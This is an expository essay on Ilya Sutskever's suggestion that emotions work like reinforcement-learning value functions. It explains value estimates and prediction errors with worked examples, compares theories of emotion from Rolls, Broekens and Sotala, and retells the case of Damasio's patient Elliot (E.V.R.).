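# Emotions as value functions in human learning and decision-making

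## Sutskever's suggestion and what a value function is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. The reward often comes late. A chess program gets none until the game is over, although the move that lost the game may have come forty moves earlier. Many programs therefore also keep a running estimate of how much reward is still to come from the current situation. This estimate is called the value function, and it lets a program detect a bad move when it happens.

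People also react to events before they know how things will turn out. A driver who drifts towards the kerb feels alarm before any collision, and a student may feel uneasy about a proof long before finishing it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, suggested that such feelings do in people roughly what a value function does in a program. He said this in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* on 25 November 2025. He discussed the idea for only a few minutes, hedged often, and made more than one claim.

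### The exchange with Patel

The subject came up when Patel asked what in a human life corresponds to pre-training, the stage in which developers train a language model on an enormous body of text before any trial-and-error learning. He suggested the first fifteen or so years of life, or evolution. Sutskever thought both comparisons were partly right. He said that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He added that evolution might have an edge over pre-training, and explained this with the case of a patient he had read about.

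The man had suffered a stroke or an accident (Sutskever was not sure which) and afterwards felt no emotion. He didn't get sad, angry or animated. He still spoke well, solved small puzzles and did normally on tests, but he had become very bad at making decisions. He took hours to choose a pair of socks and made poor financial decisions. Sutskever was recounting to Patel, from memory, something he had read, and he named neither the man nor the source. He asked what part built-in emotions play in making a person "a viable agent", and said that good enough pre-training might yield the same thing, or might not.

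Patel introduced the technical term, describing the missing ingredient as an "almost value function-like thing" that indicates to a person the end reward of a decision. He then asked what emotion corresponds to in machine learning. "It should be some kind of a value function thing," Sutskever answered. He immediately qualified this, saying he saw no great analogy because value functions did not play a prominent role in developers' work at the time.

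Patel asked Sutskever to explain the term. In the plain form of reinforcement learning, which Sutskever took to be the form behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, a model works on a problem for thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps, produces a solution and receives a grade. Training then applies that grade to every step, so the model learns nothing until it has produced a solution. A value function can sometimes indicate earlier whether things are going well. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that the move was bad, and that whatever led up to it was bad too. Similarly, a model working on a math problem might conclude after a thousand steps that its approach is unpromising. That conclusion can serve as a training signal for the choice, a thousand steps earlier, to take that approach.

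Patel objected, drawing on DeepSeek's paper on R1, that a model may be unable to learn the value of a half-finished attempt because so many different paths lead through a problem. In coding, for example, a wrong idea is often followed by backtracking and a fix. Sutskever called this objection a "lack of faith in deep learning". He agreed that the learning might be difficult, but expected developers to use value functions in the future if they were not already doing so. He offered no results to support this engineering forecast.

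He then restated his point about the patient in a weaker form. He told Patel that maybe the case suggests that "the value function of humans is modulated by emotions in some important way", one that evolution hardcoded. In his earlier answer, emotion is the value function, or a kind of one, whereas in the restatement people have a value function and emotions act on it. CTech's report on the interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, uses the stronger version in a heading, "Emotion as the Value Function", and the weaker one in the text beneath. It also presents current AI systems as struggling to correct themselves because they lack such a mechanism, a firmer claim than any Sutskever made about emotion.

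Patel was struck that emotions are so useful despite being so simple. Sutskever agreed that they are simple, and thought researchers might even be able to map them out completely in terms a person could understand. He also thought their simplicity explains their usefulness, because simple mechanisms are useful across a very broad range of situations, though complex ones can also be very useful. He said that most human emotions come from mammalian ancestors, with a little adjustment in the hominid line, and that they are still useful in a world quite unlike the ancestral one. They also sometimes mislead people, as hunger does where food is abundant, though he was not sure that hunger counts as an emotion.

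### Reward, value and prediction error

Sutskever's definition of a value function was informal. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard exact definitions in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The first chapter, *Introduction*, lists the parts of a learning system, and the third, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gives the mathematics.

*Reward* is a number that the learner receives at each step, and the learner's only aim is to make the total as large as possible. Sutton and Barto write that the natural rewards in chess are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. They advise against rewarding a program for capturing pieces, because it might then find a way to take them even if it lost the game. So losing a piece in Sutskever's example gives a reward of zero but lowers the expectation of winning.

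A *policy* is the rule by which the learner chooses its actions. Formally it assigns, in each situation, a probability to each possible action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count more. Sutton and Barto also give a technical reason for discounting. In a task that never ends, the plain sum of rewards could be infinite, but the discounted sum stays finite as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

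The *value function* V gives, for each situation s, the return that the learner can expect on average if it starts from s and follows its policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, starting from s.

The definition of value includes the policy because a situation's value depends on how the learner will act from then on. The same chess position is worth more to a grandmaster than to a beginner, because the grandmaster will play the rest of the game better. A situation can have low reward but high value, as a painful treatment does when it leads to a cure. The environment supplies rewards directly, but the learner has to estimate values and keep re-estimating them from everything it observes. Sutton and Barto consider the central role of value estimation arguably the most important lesson from six decades of work on reinforcement learning.

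The value of one situation constrains the value of the one before it. If a learner moves from s to a new situation s′ and collects the reward r on the way, then on average V(s) should equal r plus the discounted value of s′. Any gap between the two is the *prediction error*, written δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

δ is positive when things are going better than expected and negative when they are going worse. In *Temporal-Difference Learning*, the sixth chapter of the textbook, Sutton and Barto use δ to correct the earlier estimate, V(s). The learner multiplies δ by a fraction called the step size and adds the result to V(s). Although δ measures the error in the estimate made in s, the learner can compute it only one step later, after reaching the next state.

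Some systems keep the policy, which chooses actions, separate from the value function. The part that holds the value function is called the *critic*. It supplies the prediction errors that make the policy more likely to repeat some actions and less likely to repeat others. When Sutskever spoke of getting "a reward signal" for a choice made a thousand steps earlier, he meant this kind of signal. In the textbook's terms it is not a reward, because the task has not yet produced one.

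### A task in three steps

Suppose a learner moves through three positions in order and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the third. Every other reward is 0, and γ is 0.9. The third position is worth 1 because the reward comes on the next step. The second is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the first is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

A learner that holds these estimates and makes the right moves has nothing to correct, because its prediction error is zero at every step. For the move from the first position to the second, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. At the last step, the reward of 1 is exactly what the learner expected.

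Now suppose that the learner blunders at the second position and lands in a bad position worth only 0.2. From there, one attempt in five still brings the reward of 1 on the next step, and the other four bring nothing. No reward has come in yet, so r is 0 and

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.72.

The error is available as soon as the learner reaches the bad position, before the task ends. The learner can use it to make its policy less likely to repeat that move, and to lower its estimate for the second position, which was too high given that the learner sometimes blunders there. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.828.

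At the same moment, a learner that is scored only at the end has made two moves and received two rewards of zero, just as it would have in a flawless run. It therefore has no information about the blunder until the final score arrives.

Waiting for the final score does not immediately show which move was bad either. In four out of five runs with the blunder, the final score is 0, and the learner marks down every move, including the sound first one. In the fifth, the score is 1 by luck, and the blunder gets as much credit as a good move would. The difference appears only in the average over many runs, which is 0.2 for the blunder and 1 for the right move. The problem of working out which earlier steps caused a later success or failure is called *credit assignment*.

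The example is simplified in two ways that favor the value function. First, it assumes that the critic's estimate for the bad position was correct. If the critic had wrongly put that position at 0.95, the error would have been only 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.9 = −0.045, and the blunder would have barely registered. Patel's objection, from the R1 paper, is that learning these estimates may be very hard for long chains of reasoning. Second, the example doesn't show how slowly corrections spread to earlier positions. Under the simplest rule, the error of −0.72 changes only the estimate for the second position. The estimate for the first stays at 0.81 until a later run passes through it and is updated using the second position's lowered estimate. At that rate, a correction would need many runs to reach a position a thousand steps back. Sutton and Barto describe other methods that lie between the one-step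 rule and waiting for the final result, and Sutskever's thousand-step case would need something of that kind.

Sutton and Barto's everyday example is a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office at six and expects to be home in 30 minutes. Twenty minutes later she comes off the highway, having made good time, and expects another 15. Then she gets stuck behind a slow truck, and after ten minutes she still expects another 10. The stretch after the highway ends up taking 23 minutes. If she learns only from the outcome, she has to get home before she can raise the 15-minute estimate by 8. Prediction errors let her raise it by 5 while she is still behind the truck, because the ten minutes she has spent plus the ten to go make 20. On another day she is in a traffic jam 25 minutes after leaving and expects to need 25 more. Sutton and Barto say she can start shifting her initial 30-minute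 estimate towards 50 while she is still in the jam.

### Learning and choosing

Sutskever also used driving as an example, but for a different purpose. Patel had asked how a teenager learns to drive without a teacher who scores every manoeuvre. Sutskever answered that teenagers have their value function. They sense from the start how badly they are driving and how unsure they are, and they are good enough after ten hours. He called the human value function very robust, with a few exceptions around addiction.

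The commuter in the textbook bases her estimates on having made the journey many times, but the teenager has no such experience. If the sense of driving badly is a value estimate, it must come from years as a passenger or a cyclist, an inborn alarm at fast-approaching objects, or an ability to apply existing knowledge to a new task. Sutskever did not say which, and he cited no measurement. It is also unclear whether the teenager relies on a feeling at all, since a teenager can see that the car is over the line.

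When Patel asked what a new recipe for training should contain, Sutskever replied that value functions would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that a learner could achieve the same things without one, "just more slowly". The three-step example supports this, since a learner with only final scores does eventually find the blunder. Sutton and Barto agree that value functions are not strictly necessary. Evolutionary methods, for instance, run many fixed policies for a long time, keep the ones that collect the most reward, vary them at random and repeat. These methods can be effective when the set of possible policies is small, when good policies are common in it, or when there is plenty of time to search.

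This limit is hard to reconcile with the patient's behaviour. He learned to dress decades ago but needs hours to pick a pair of socks, so his difficulty is in choosing rather than learning. The textbook definitions allow for both kinds of failure, because a value function can do two jobs. In some systems, it acts as a critic, supplying prediction errors that shape the policy during training. The trained policy can then produce behaviour on its own, and an engineer could delete the critic without changing a single action. In other systems, the learner estimates the value of each available action and picks the one with the highest estimate, so without the estimates it would have no basis for choosing.

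The patient's trouble choosing socks fits a system that uses value estimates to make choices. His bad financial decisions fit either that kind of system or one that uses the estimates to learn. He may have had poor estimates when he chose, or he may have failed to learn from his losses. Sutskever's phrase "just more slowly" is true of training without a value function, but it doesn't cover choosing. If the patient supports the comparison at all, human value estimates must take part in the decision itself, which Sutskever's account of training runs doesn't require.

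Sutskever did not think value functions were the main thing missing from AI. He told Patel that the more fundamental problem is that models generalise dramatically worse than people. People learn mathematics and programming well, although their ancestors did neither, and he took this as a sign that human learning depends more on some better general principle than on a complicated inheritance. By his reasoning, inborn emotions could explain only part of the human advantage, though they might still be a useful part if simple signals work as broadly as he supposes.

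### Four readings of the claim

An emotion is a short response to an event. It changes the body, attention and readiness to act, and the person usually feels it. A mood is a longer-lasting state of feeling that no single event causes. Either could correspond to several of the quantities above, and the interview moves between them. The three-step task helps to tell these possibilities apart, because each implies that feelings would change differently during the run with the blunder.

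Sutskever's first answer, in Patel's phrase, is emotion as the value estimate. On this view, feeling would rise a little as the learner nears the goal, fall from 0.9 to 0.2 at the blunder, and stay low until the outcome. It would follow long-run prospects even when immediate experience conflicts with them, so a patient in a painful but promising treatment would feel good about it on balance. It could also be mistaken, and experience should correct it.

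If emotion were the reward itself, a person doing the three-step task would feel nothing at the blunder and would feel pleasure only at the final payoff. Sutton and Barto liken rewards to pleasure and pain, and values to "a more refined and farsighted judgment" of how pleased we are with our situation. This is an analogy rather than a finding, and it divides feeling between reward and value. Late in the interview, Patel said that ancient drives still steer modern people towards success, but that he did not know whether to call them a value function or a reward function.

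If hunger, Sutskever's example, were a learned value estimate, it should improve with experience when it leads people to eat too much. Yet hunger keeps leading people to overeat even when they know the effects. It therefore looks more like a built-in reward, or an estimate that experience cannot change, than a learned value.

**Emotion as the prediction error.** Daswani and Leike (2015) proposed defining happiness in a reinforcement-learning agent as the prediction error. They drew up a list of conditions that a definition should meet, and reported that this one meets most of them and is compatible with research on people. In the run with the blunder, feeling would drop by 0.72 and then return to zero while the learner was still in the bad position, with a further dip of 0.2 if the last attempt failed. Feeling would thus track changes in the learner's prospects rather than the prospects themselves.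 A success that the learner fully expected would bring no happiness, which seems odd at first. The definition covers only happiness, so an account of fear or anger would need something more.

In Sutskever's restatement, emotion changes these quantities but is not one of them. If an emotional state lowered the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5, the three positions would be worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The same blunder would then produce an error of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.4 instead of −0.72, so the learner would react less to the same mistake. A modulator could also change the step size or what counts as rewarding. Sutskever described a change in what is rewarding when he called people "semi-RL agents", who pursue one reward until emotion makes them tire of it and then pursue another, but his restatement concerned the value function.

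| Reading | On the correct path | At the blunder | If the run then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | Rises: 0.81, 0.9, 1 | Falls from 0.9 to 0.2 | Falls to 0 |
| Reward | 0 until the final 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error | 0 throughout | −0.72 | −0.2 |
| Modulator | No fixed course | Depends on what it changes | Depends on what it changes |

Value, reward and prediction error are each a single number. An account that equates emotion with one of them covers only how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, which psychologists call *valence*. It leaves out other differences between emotions. Fear and anger, for example, may be equally unpleasant, but fear pushes a person away from a threat and anger pushes them towards it. The modulator reading can treat fear and anger as different adjustments, but almost any observation fits it until someone specifies which quantity a given emotion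 changes, and in which direction.

Different readings can also be true of different emotions. Dread resembles a low value estimate, while relief resembles a positive prediction error. Sutskever's patient does not help to choose among the readings. Values predict rewards, so a man who lost his sense of reward would eventually lose his value estimates too. Without value estimates, he could not compare two pairs of socks. A man who lost his prediction errors would repeat a bad investment, and one who lost a modulator might have either problem.

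## Theories that match emotions to parts of a learning system

The idea that emotion is a value estimate is much older than Sutskever's interview. In 1982 Bozinovski described a learning program in which emotion was the total reward that the program expected from an action. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers on programs and robots with some form of emotion, and all four readings appear among them. Fear is a separate value function that learns from penalties in one program, the worst value ever recorded for a situation in another, and an anticipated prediction error or a reaction to collisions in others. A programmer can call any of these quantities "fear", so a working program does not show which match is right. Theories of human and animal emotion at least give reasons for choosing one match over another.

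### Emotions as responses to reward

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce when they arrive, stop or fail to arrive. A reward is anything a person or animal will work for, and a punisher is anything they will avoid or escape. Winning a large sum produces happiness, and the sound of a fast-approaching bus produces fear. Losing a reward produces anger if the person can do something about it and sadness if they can't. When pain ends, the person feels relief.

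Rolls's theory supports three readings, each for different emotions. Some emotions fit the reward reading. Frustration behaves like a negative prediction error, since a missing reward frustrates only someone who expected it. The pleasure an animal takes in the sight of food, once it has learned how the food tastes, is a value estimate, and Rolls calls this learned state an "expected value" signal. The forum post *Emotions = Reward Functions* comes closer to a pure reward reading. It treats inborn feelings as the reward functions from which an infant learns its first values, and all later goals as built on those.

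Joost Broekens, a computer scientist at Delft, argues against equating emotion with reward. In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018), he points out that rewards come in specific kinds, such as sweetness or gentle touch, whereas joy is the same whether money or a holiday caused it. Rolls disagrees because he thinks missing out on ice cream feels very different from missing out on a pleasant touch.

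Broekens also compares a person who has just won half a million with one who had a million and has just lost half of it. Both now have the same amount, but one is delighted and the other distressed. This example counts against tying joy to how well off a person is, but it doesn't refute the reward reading, because a gain and a loss are different rewards. A better argument against the reward reading is that the same prize pleases people more when they didn't expect it, a finding Broekens takes from the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues.

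### Emotions as changes in prospects

Broekens himself proposes that joy is a positive prediction error and distress a negative one. He illustrates this with someone who gives flowers and gets a smile in return. Suppose the smile is worth 1, the giver at first expects nothing, and the step size is 0.5. The first smile produces an error of 1 and raises the expectation to 0.5. The second produces an error of 0.5 and the third 0.25, which brings the expectation to 0.875. If the fourth bunch gets no smile, the error is −0.875. On this account, joy fades over the first three smiles while the value estimate rises, so joy cannot be the value estimate. It cannot be the reward either, since the three smiles were equally rewarding.

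Broekens treats hope and fear as prediction errors that a person produces by imagining what might happen. He describes his wife gripping their six-year-old son at the edge of a ravine. She imagines him falling, and the imagined loss produces a real negative error, which she feels as fear. The boy doesn't imagine falling and is not afraid. On this view, fear requires a model of what could happen next, whereas distress requires only a comparison with what the person expected. Broekens, Moerland and Jonker simulated this with a program walking along a slippery cliff. Its fear signal grew when the edge was closer, when it simulated more possible walks and when it assumed less control over its own steps. These results agree with what psychologists report about people, although the simulation contains only the causes of fear that the programmers put in.

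Broekens claims that *all* emotions are prediction errors, and his narrow definition of emotion makes this easier to defend. He defines an emotion as a positive or negative reaction to a change, which is already close to a prediction error, and he excludes pain, hunger, rage, sexual desire, startle, surprise and disgust at a foul taste. He also excludes mood, but suggests that it might be the value estimate itself, an idea he says needs further investigation. This would explain why depressed people react less to sad events, since their estimate is already low and has little room to fall. If the idea holds, the value reading is right for moods and the prediction-error reading is right for emotions.

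### Values attached to concepts and thoughts

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, a paper motivated by AI alignment, Kaj Sotala (2016) looks for a definition of human values that a machine could learn. He proposes that people attach positive or negative feeling, which he calls affect, to concepts, and that this affect at least partly encodes the brain's value function. In his best example, a person with a snake phobia refuses to visit the zoo, then becomes anxious about any occasion where someone might suggest the zoo, and later about occasions that might lead to those. A reinforcement learner likewise passes a negative value back from one situation to those that come before it.

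Sotala treats an emotional episode as a source of reward, and the lasting affect attached to a concept as that concept's value. He suggests that evolution made emotions such as sadness rewarding or punishing in themselves, so that they teach a person which concepts to value. As evidence that emotions help learning, he cites a simulation by Marinier and Laird in which a program with simple emotions learned faster than one without. However, Moerland and colleagues found that the emotional program also received an estimate of its distance from the goal, which the other program did not have. This extra information could explain the faster learning.

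Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, assigns the score to thoughts. He calls it valence, and it measures how strongly a thought attracts or repels the person who has it. Valence is a value estimate if it reflects the reward that the person expects from acting on the thought. Someone whose thoughts all had the same valence would struggle to make decisions, as the patient did with socks.

### Waiting for an exam result

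Sotala's and Broekens's theories make different predictions about the same event. Suppose a student must pass an exam to get a place on a course. The place is worth 1, having no place is worth 0, and there is no discounting. Before the exam, she puts her chance of passing at 0.6. The exam goes well, and she leaves thinking her chance is 0.8. The result comes three weeks later.

| Moment | Feeling as value estimate | Feeling as prediction error |
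|---|---|---|
| Leaving the exam room | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| During the three weeks | 0.8 | 0, unless she imagines the result |
| She passes | 1 | +0.2 |
| She fails | 0 | −0.8 |
| A month later, before the course starts | Still 1 or 0 | 0 |

If feeling is a value estimate, a confident student should enjoy the three weeks of waiting more than a doubtful one. If feeling is a prediction error, how they feel while they wait depends on what they imagine, not on how confident they are. Our student has an error of −0.8 when she imagines failure and +0.2 when she imagines success. If she imagines each result as often as she thinks it likely, the errors cancel out (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0). If she dwells on failure, she will be anxious however good her chances are.

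The theories also disagree about pessimism. Broekens remarks that convincing yourself you will fail an exam makes failing it slightly less bad. Suppose the student talks her estimate down from 0.8 to 0.3 during the wait. She has an error of −0.5 when she lowers the estimate and only −0.3 when she fails, though the total is still −0.8. On the value account, her pessimism doesn't help, because she spends the wait at 0.3 instead of 0.8 and ends at 0 anyway.

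Many people would recognise experiences from both columns. A student can feel low for three weeks and then feel a sharp jolt when she opens the letter. If mood follows the value estimate and emotion follows the error, researchers would have to ask about mood and emotion separately, because a single question about how she feels would mix them.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking complicates every attempt to match emotions to parts of a learning system. Wanting is close to appetite or craving, and liking is close to how good a food tastes. Sotala reports Berridge's finding that the two depend on distinct brain processes and that an intervention can suppress one without the other, so a person can want something without enjoying it.

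A value estimate that guides choices should resemble wanting, because it concerns future reward and moves the learner towards it. Liking seems closer to the reward itself, which is where Broekens places it. Sotala places the value function mainly in liking, though he concedes that it may not lie entirely there. He argues that things people both want and enjoy seem to matter more than compulsions. That is a good reason for an AI system to give enjoyment more weight, but it isn't evidence about where the brain keeps its value estimates.

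An experiment with rats, which Sotala also cites, raises a further difficulty. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but after the experimenters deprived them of salt, they wanted the water even before they had tasted it while deprived. A value learned only from past tastings would still have been negative. The rats' brains must have recalculated the value from the body's new state, which a fixed table of learned values cannot do.

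### One number and many emotions

Fear, anger and disgust can be equally unpleasant, so a single number is not enough to distinguish them. If the student fails and her prediction error is −0.8, we can't predict from this number alone whether she will appeal against the mark or stay in bed.

Appraisal theory, a leading psychological account of emotion, explains the difference by several judgements a person makes at once, such as whether an event is new, whether it helps or harms her goals, who caused it and whether she can cope with it. Anger follows when she judges someone else responsible for a harm and feels she has some power to respond. Sadness follows when she judges that something is lost for good, and it leads her to give up a goal she can no longer reach. Rolls's theory includes one such judgement, since he distinguishes anger from sadness by whether action is possible. A right of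 appeal could therefore change the student's emotion while the number stays at −0.8.

Broekens accepts part of the objection. He treats anger as a negative prediction error that one person communicates to another, and guilt as the correction that follows in the person who caused the harm. Both require the learner to hold someone responsible for an action, which he concedes standard reinforcement learning cannot do. Moerland and colleagues note that appraisal theory describes the structure of emotions well but explains little about where the judgements come from. Programmers also disagree about how to calculate these judgements. One group calculated the judgement of control from how often the program had visited a situation, and another from the program's ratio of successes to failures.

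One way to answer the objection is to give the critic several outputs, which engineers call a vector-valued critic. Suppose one route home offers a guaranteed reward of 0.5, and another offers 0.9 along with an expected injury of −0.4. Both routes total 0.5, but a critic that reports injury separately can still make the learner cautious on the second. The program with its own value function for fear works this way. Rolls's theory would require many more outputs, since he estimates that there are about 100 inborn rewards and punishers, each with its own kind of feeling.

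A learner with many outputs still has to choose. An animal that must decide whether a meal is worth the risk of injury needs to weigh hunger against pain, and Broekens argues that some common currency must therefore exist at the moment of choice. Programs based on bodily needs show how many quantities can produce one. Moerland and colleagues write the total need as

D = θ₁|h₁* − h₁| + θ₂|h₂* − h₂| + …

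where each h is the current level of something the body needs, h* is its ideal level and θ is its importance. In many of these programs, the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D. Suppose the ideal salt level is 10 and a drink adds 3. With θ = 1, an animal at level 6 sees its need fall from 4 to 1, a reward of 3. An animal already at 10 sees its need rise from 0 to 3, a reward of −3. The same drink is good for one animal and bad for the other, as it was for the rats before and after they lost salt.

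Another answer is that emotions are modes that change the policy. The social robot Maggie includes fear in its description of its situation, so it learns one set of action values for when it is afraid and another for when it is not. Other programs switch to a different behaviour when frustration is high. Fear and anger could then be equally bad but make different actions attractive. This version of the modulator reading also allows for effects on attention and memory. Sotala gives the example of a person walking alone at night who starts to sort the surroundings into dangerous and safe and suddenly finds a familiar route unpleasant. Broekens cites evidence that moods bring back matching memories. These effects change how a person interprets the situation, so they alter the input to a value function as well as its output.

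A theory that treats emotions as modulators still has to specify what each emotion changes. Shi and colleagues linked fear to the step size, while von Haugwitz and colleagues set the discount factor at 1 minus the level of fear, so that more fear gives later rewards less weight. The two designs don't show which approach is closer to human fear.

Williams and colleagues avoided making this choice in advance. They trained a robot's navigation system with two adjustable internal signals and named the signals only afterwards. One, which they called "happy", responded to progress and control and made the robot go faster. The other, which they called "fear", responded to pain and novelty and slowed it down. This supports the modulator reading better than a hand-built link does, because the signals developed from what helped the robot navigate, though people still supplied the names.

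The one-number objection therefore leaves standing both the narrower claim about valence and Sutskever's restatement.

### Are emotions simple?

One commentator on the interview rejected Sutskever's view that emotions are simple, arguing that they seem simple only because most people know little about them. Few people could explain how awe differs from wonder, or shame from guilt. The commentator also doubted that thought and emotion are clearly distinct, since an intuition that something is true could count as either.

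The two sides may be describing different parts of an emotion. In Broekens's analysis, guilt requires a person to recognise that someone else has been harmed and that she caused it. The negative signal that follows could still be a single number. Children's development is consistent with this. Broekens cites research in which young babies showed only general pleasure and distress. Anger appeared at around four to six months, and fear at seven or eight. On his account, the basic signal is present early, and new emotions appear as the child becomes able to make new judgements.

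Rolls also derives many different emotions from a few factors, such as which reward is involved, how strong it is and whether it arrived. The table in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) includes sweetness and pain, but also more complex rewards such as reputation and solving an intellectual problem. A receptor on the tongue can detect sugar, but the brain has to understand what other people think to detect a good reputation. Sutskever hopes that researchers might map out human emotions completely. That is plausible for the final signal, but mapping the judgements behind it would mean mapping much of human thought as well.

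### Whether the feeling does any work

Theory can show that two proposals conflict and where to look for the difference, as in the exam example, but it cannot show that a brain calculates any of these quantities. Sotala says that his proposal is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. Broekens leaves reproducing the emotional intensities measured in experiments to future work. He also considers adults poor subjects for such tests because they regulate their emotions and act largely from habit, which would make a negative result easy to explain away. Moerland and colleagues found no group that had reused another's test scenario.

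The theories also disagree about whether feelings influence decisions at all. Broekens writes that the expected loss changes what a person does, and that fear expresses this calculation rather than driving behaviour. If so, someone could in principle lose the feeling, keep the calculation and still make good decisions. For Rolls, an emotional state comes between seeing a possible reward and acting to get it. Someone who lost such states should have trouble with choices that depend on an outcome's current value, but should keep established habits, which do not depend on it. Rolls also allows a separate route through reasoning, so such a person might still work out a decision.

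## Patients with frontal-lobe damage: case reports and group studies

Some people with brain damage come close to the case Rolls and Broekens disagree about, a person who has lost their feelings but can still think. They speak, remember and calculate normally, but they feel less than before and manage their lives badly. Their injuries typically include the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The man in Sutskever's story was probably one of these patients.

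### The accountant E.V.R.

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient called E.V.R. in 1985, and Loring and Meador (2006) retell the case in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*. E.V.R. was a successful accountant whose personality began to change. At 35 he had surgery to remove a large meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain) that was pressing on both frontal lobes. The surgery left damage on the underside and lower inner surface of both lobes.

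He went back to work after three months, but his behaviour had changed a great deal. He quit to join a building partnership with a former colleague who had lost his job, and he lost all his savings in the venture. Several later employers dismissed him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him and he moved in with his parents. He remarried, divorced again, and then considered marrying a socialite fourteen years older than him. He hoped she would back a business that drove wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

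He took a very long time over small matters. Shaving and washing his hair could take him a day, and before buying a minor item he compared brands, prices and ways of paying in depth. He also refused to throw away six broken fans, five broken television sets and three bags of empty juice cans.

None of this showed up in tests. Two years after the operation his verbal IQ was 120 and his memory score was 140, where 100 is average. He did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which involves sorting cards by colour, shape or number and noticing when the examiner changes the rule. Many patients with frontal damage keep using the old rule, but E.V.R. completed all six categories in only 70 sorts. One evaluation concluded that his problems were emotional and treatable with psychotherapy.

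### Whether E.V.R. is Elliot

The best-known account of such a patient is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's story of "Elliot" in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot is almost certainly E.V.R., although Damasio's chapter on him does not mention E.V.R. Damasio gave his patients pseudonyms or initials and left out identifying details. Like E.V.R., Elliot had a meningioma in his thirties, lost his savings with a disreputable partner, divorced twice and collected junk. Both men completed six categories in seventy sorts, and both had been advised to have psychotherapy after an earlier evaluation. Eslinger, then Damasio's student, helped to test Elliot.

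The bibliographies also link Elliot to E.V.R. Damasio cites a 1991 paper he published with Jeffrey Saver for Elliot's results on tests of social knowledge. *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) lists the same paper among the publications on E.V.R., whom it calls probably the best-documented case of emotional and behavioural change after damage to this region.

A few details differ. Elliot was living with a sibling when Damasio met him, whereas E.V.R. moved in with his parents. Elliot lost his job before he went into business, whereas E.V.R. gave up his job to do so. The accounts could describe different times, or some details could have been changed to disguise the patient.

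### Knowing without feeling

Damasio at first paid little attention to Elliot's emotions because they didn't seem unusual. Elliot was pleasant, composed and quietly funny. Only after many hours of conversation did Damasio notice that Elliot described the collapse of his life like an uninvolved spectator. Damasio felt he suffered more from the stories than Elliot did. Then a colleague, Daniel Tranel, showed Elliot pictures of burning houses, collapsing buildings and people about to drown. Afterwards Elliot volunteered that subjects which had once moved him strongly no longer caused any reaction, good or bad, a condition Damasio summed up as "to know but not to feel".

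Saver tested whether Elliot had forgotten how people ought to behave. In one task, Elliot had to suggest how someone who had broken a spouse's flower pot could keep the spouse from getting angry. In another, a bank teller handed over too much money, and Saver scored how often Elliot considered the consequences of keeping it. Elliot also had to work out how a newcomer to a neighbourhood might have made friends, predict how scenes in cartoons would turn out, and resolve a moral dilemma. He did as well as healthy people on these tasks, and better at considering consequences. Yet after listing many workable options in one session, he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

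Most of the tasks had not required Elliot to choose, and no one had responded to his answers in ways that changed the situation, as people do in real life. Damasio concluded that Elliot's difficulty lay late in the decision process, at or near the moment of choice, and offered two explanations. Elliot's cold reasoning may have stopped him from giving different values to different options, which left his "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". Or the landscape may have shifted too quickly for him to hold it in mind long enough to choose, which would be a subtle fault of working memory.

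The flat landscape resembles a missing value estimate, because Elliot could predict where each option would lead but could not rank the results. Damasio traces both explanations to the loss of emotion, though the lesion could also have damaged working memory directly.

Rolls allows for a separate route through reasoning, but it did not make up for what Elliot had lost. Elliot could reason, but his reasoning did not end in a choice. He also failed to learn from disastrous results, so the case involves a value function's role in both choice and learning.

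### Sutskever's retelling

Sutskever did not name the patient when he told the story to Patel. He was probably describing E.V.R., but he may have been thinking of someone else or have combined several cases. The clinical accounts support some of his details better than others.

| Sutskever's version | Clinical accounts of E.V.R. and Elliot |
|---|---|
| A stroke or an accident | A tumour and the operation to remove it |
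| Felt no emotion, including sadness and anger | Feelings greatly reduced, with quiet humour and rare, brief outbursts of anger |
| Articulate and fine on tests | Normal language, average to superior scores |
| Took hours to choose socks | Whole days on shaving and hair-washing, long deliberation over small purchases; no mention of socks |
| Made very bad financial decisions | Lost all his savings in one venture |
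| Bad at making any decisions at all | Indecisive about small things, rash about large ones; sensible answers to hypothetical questions |

Elliot kept some emotion, so his case shows what may happen when feeling is weak, not absent. The cause of the damage and the detail about the socks are minor by comparison. Sutskever also leaves out that Elliot, who hesitated over small choices, made his worst decisions readily. He went into business with a man his friends had warned him about.

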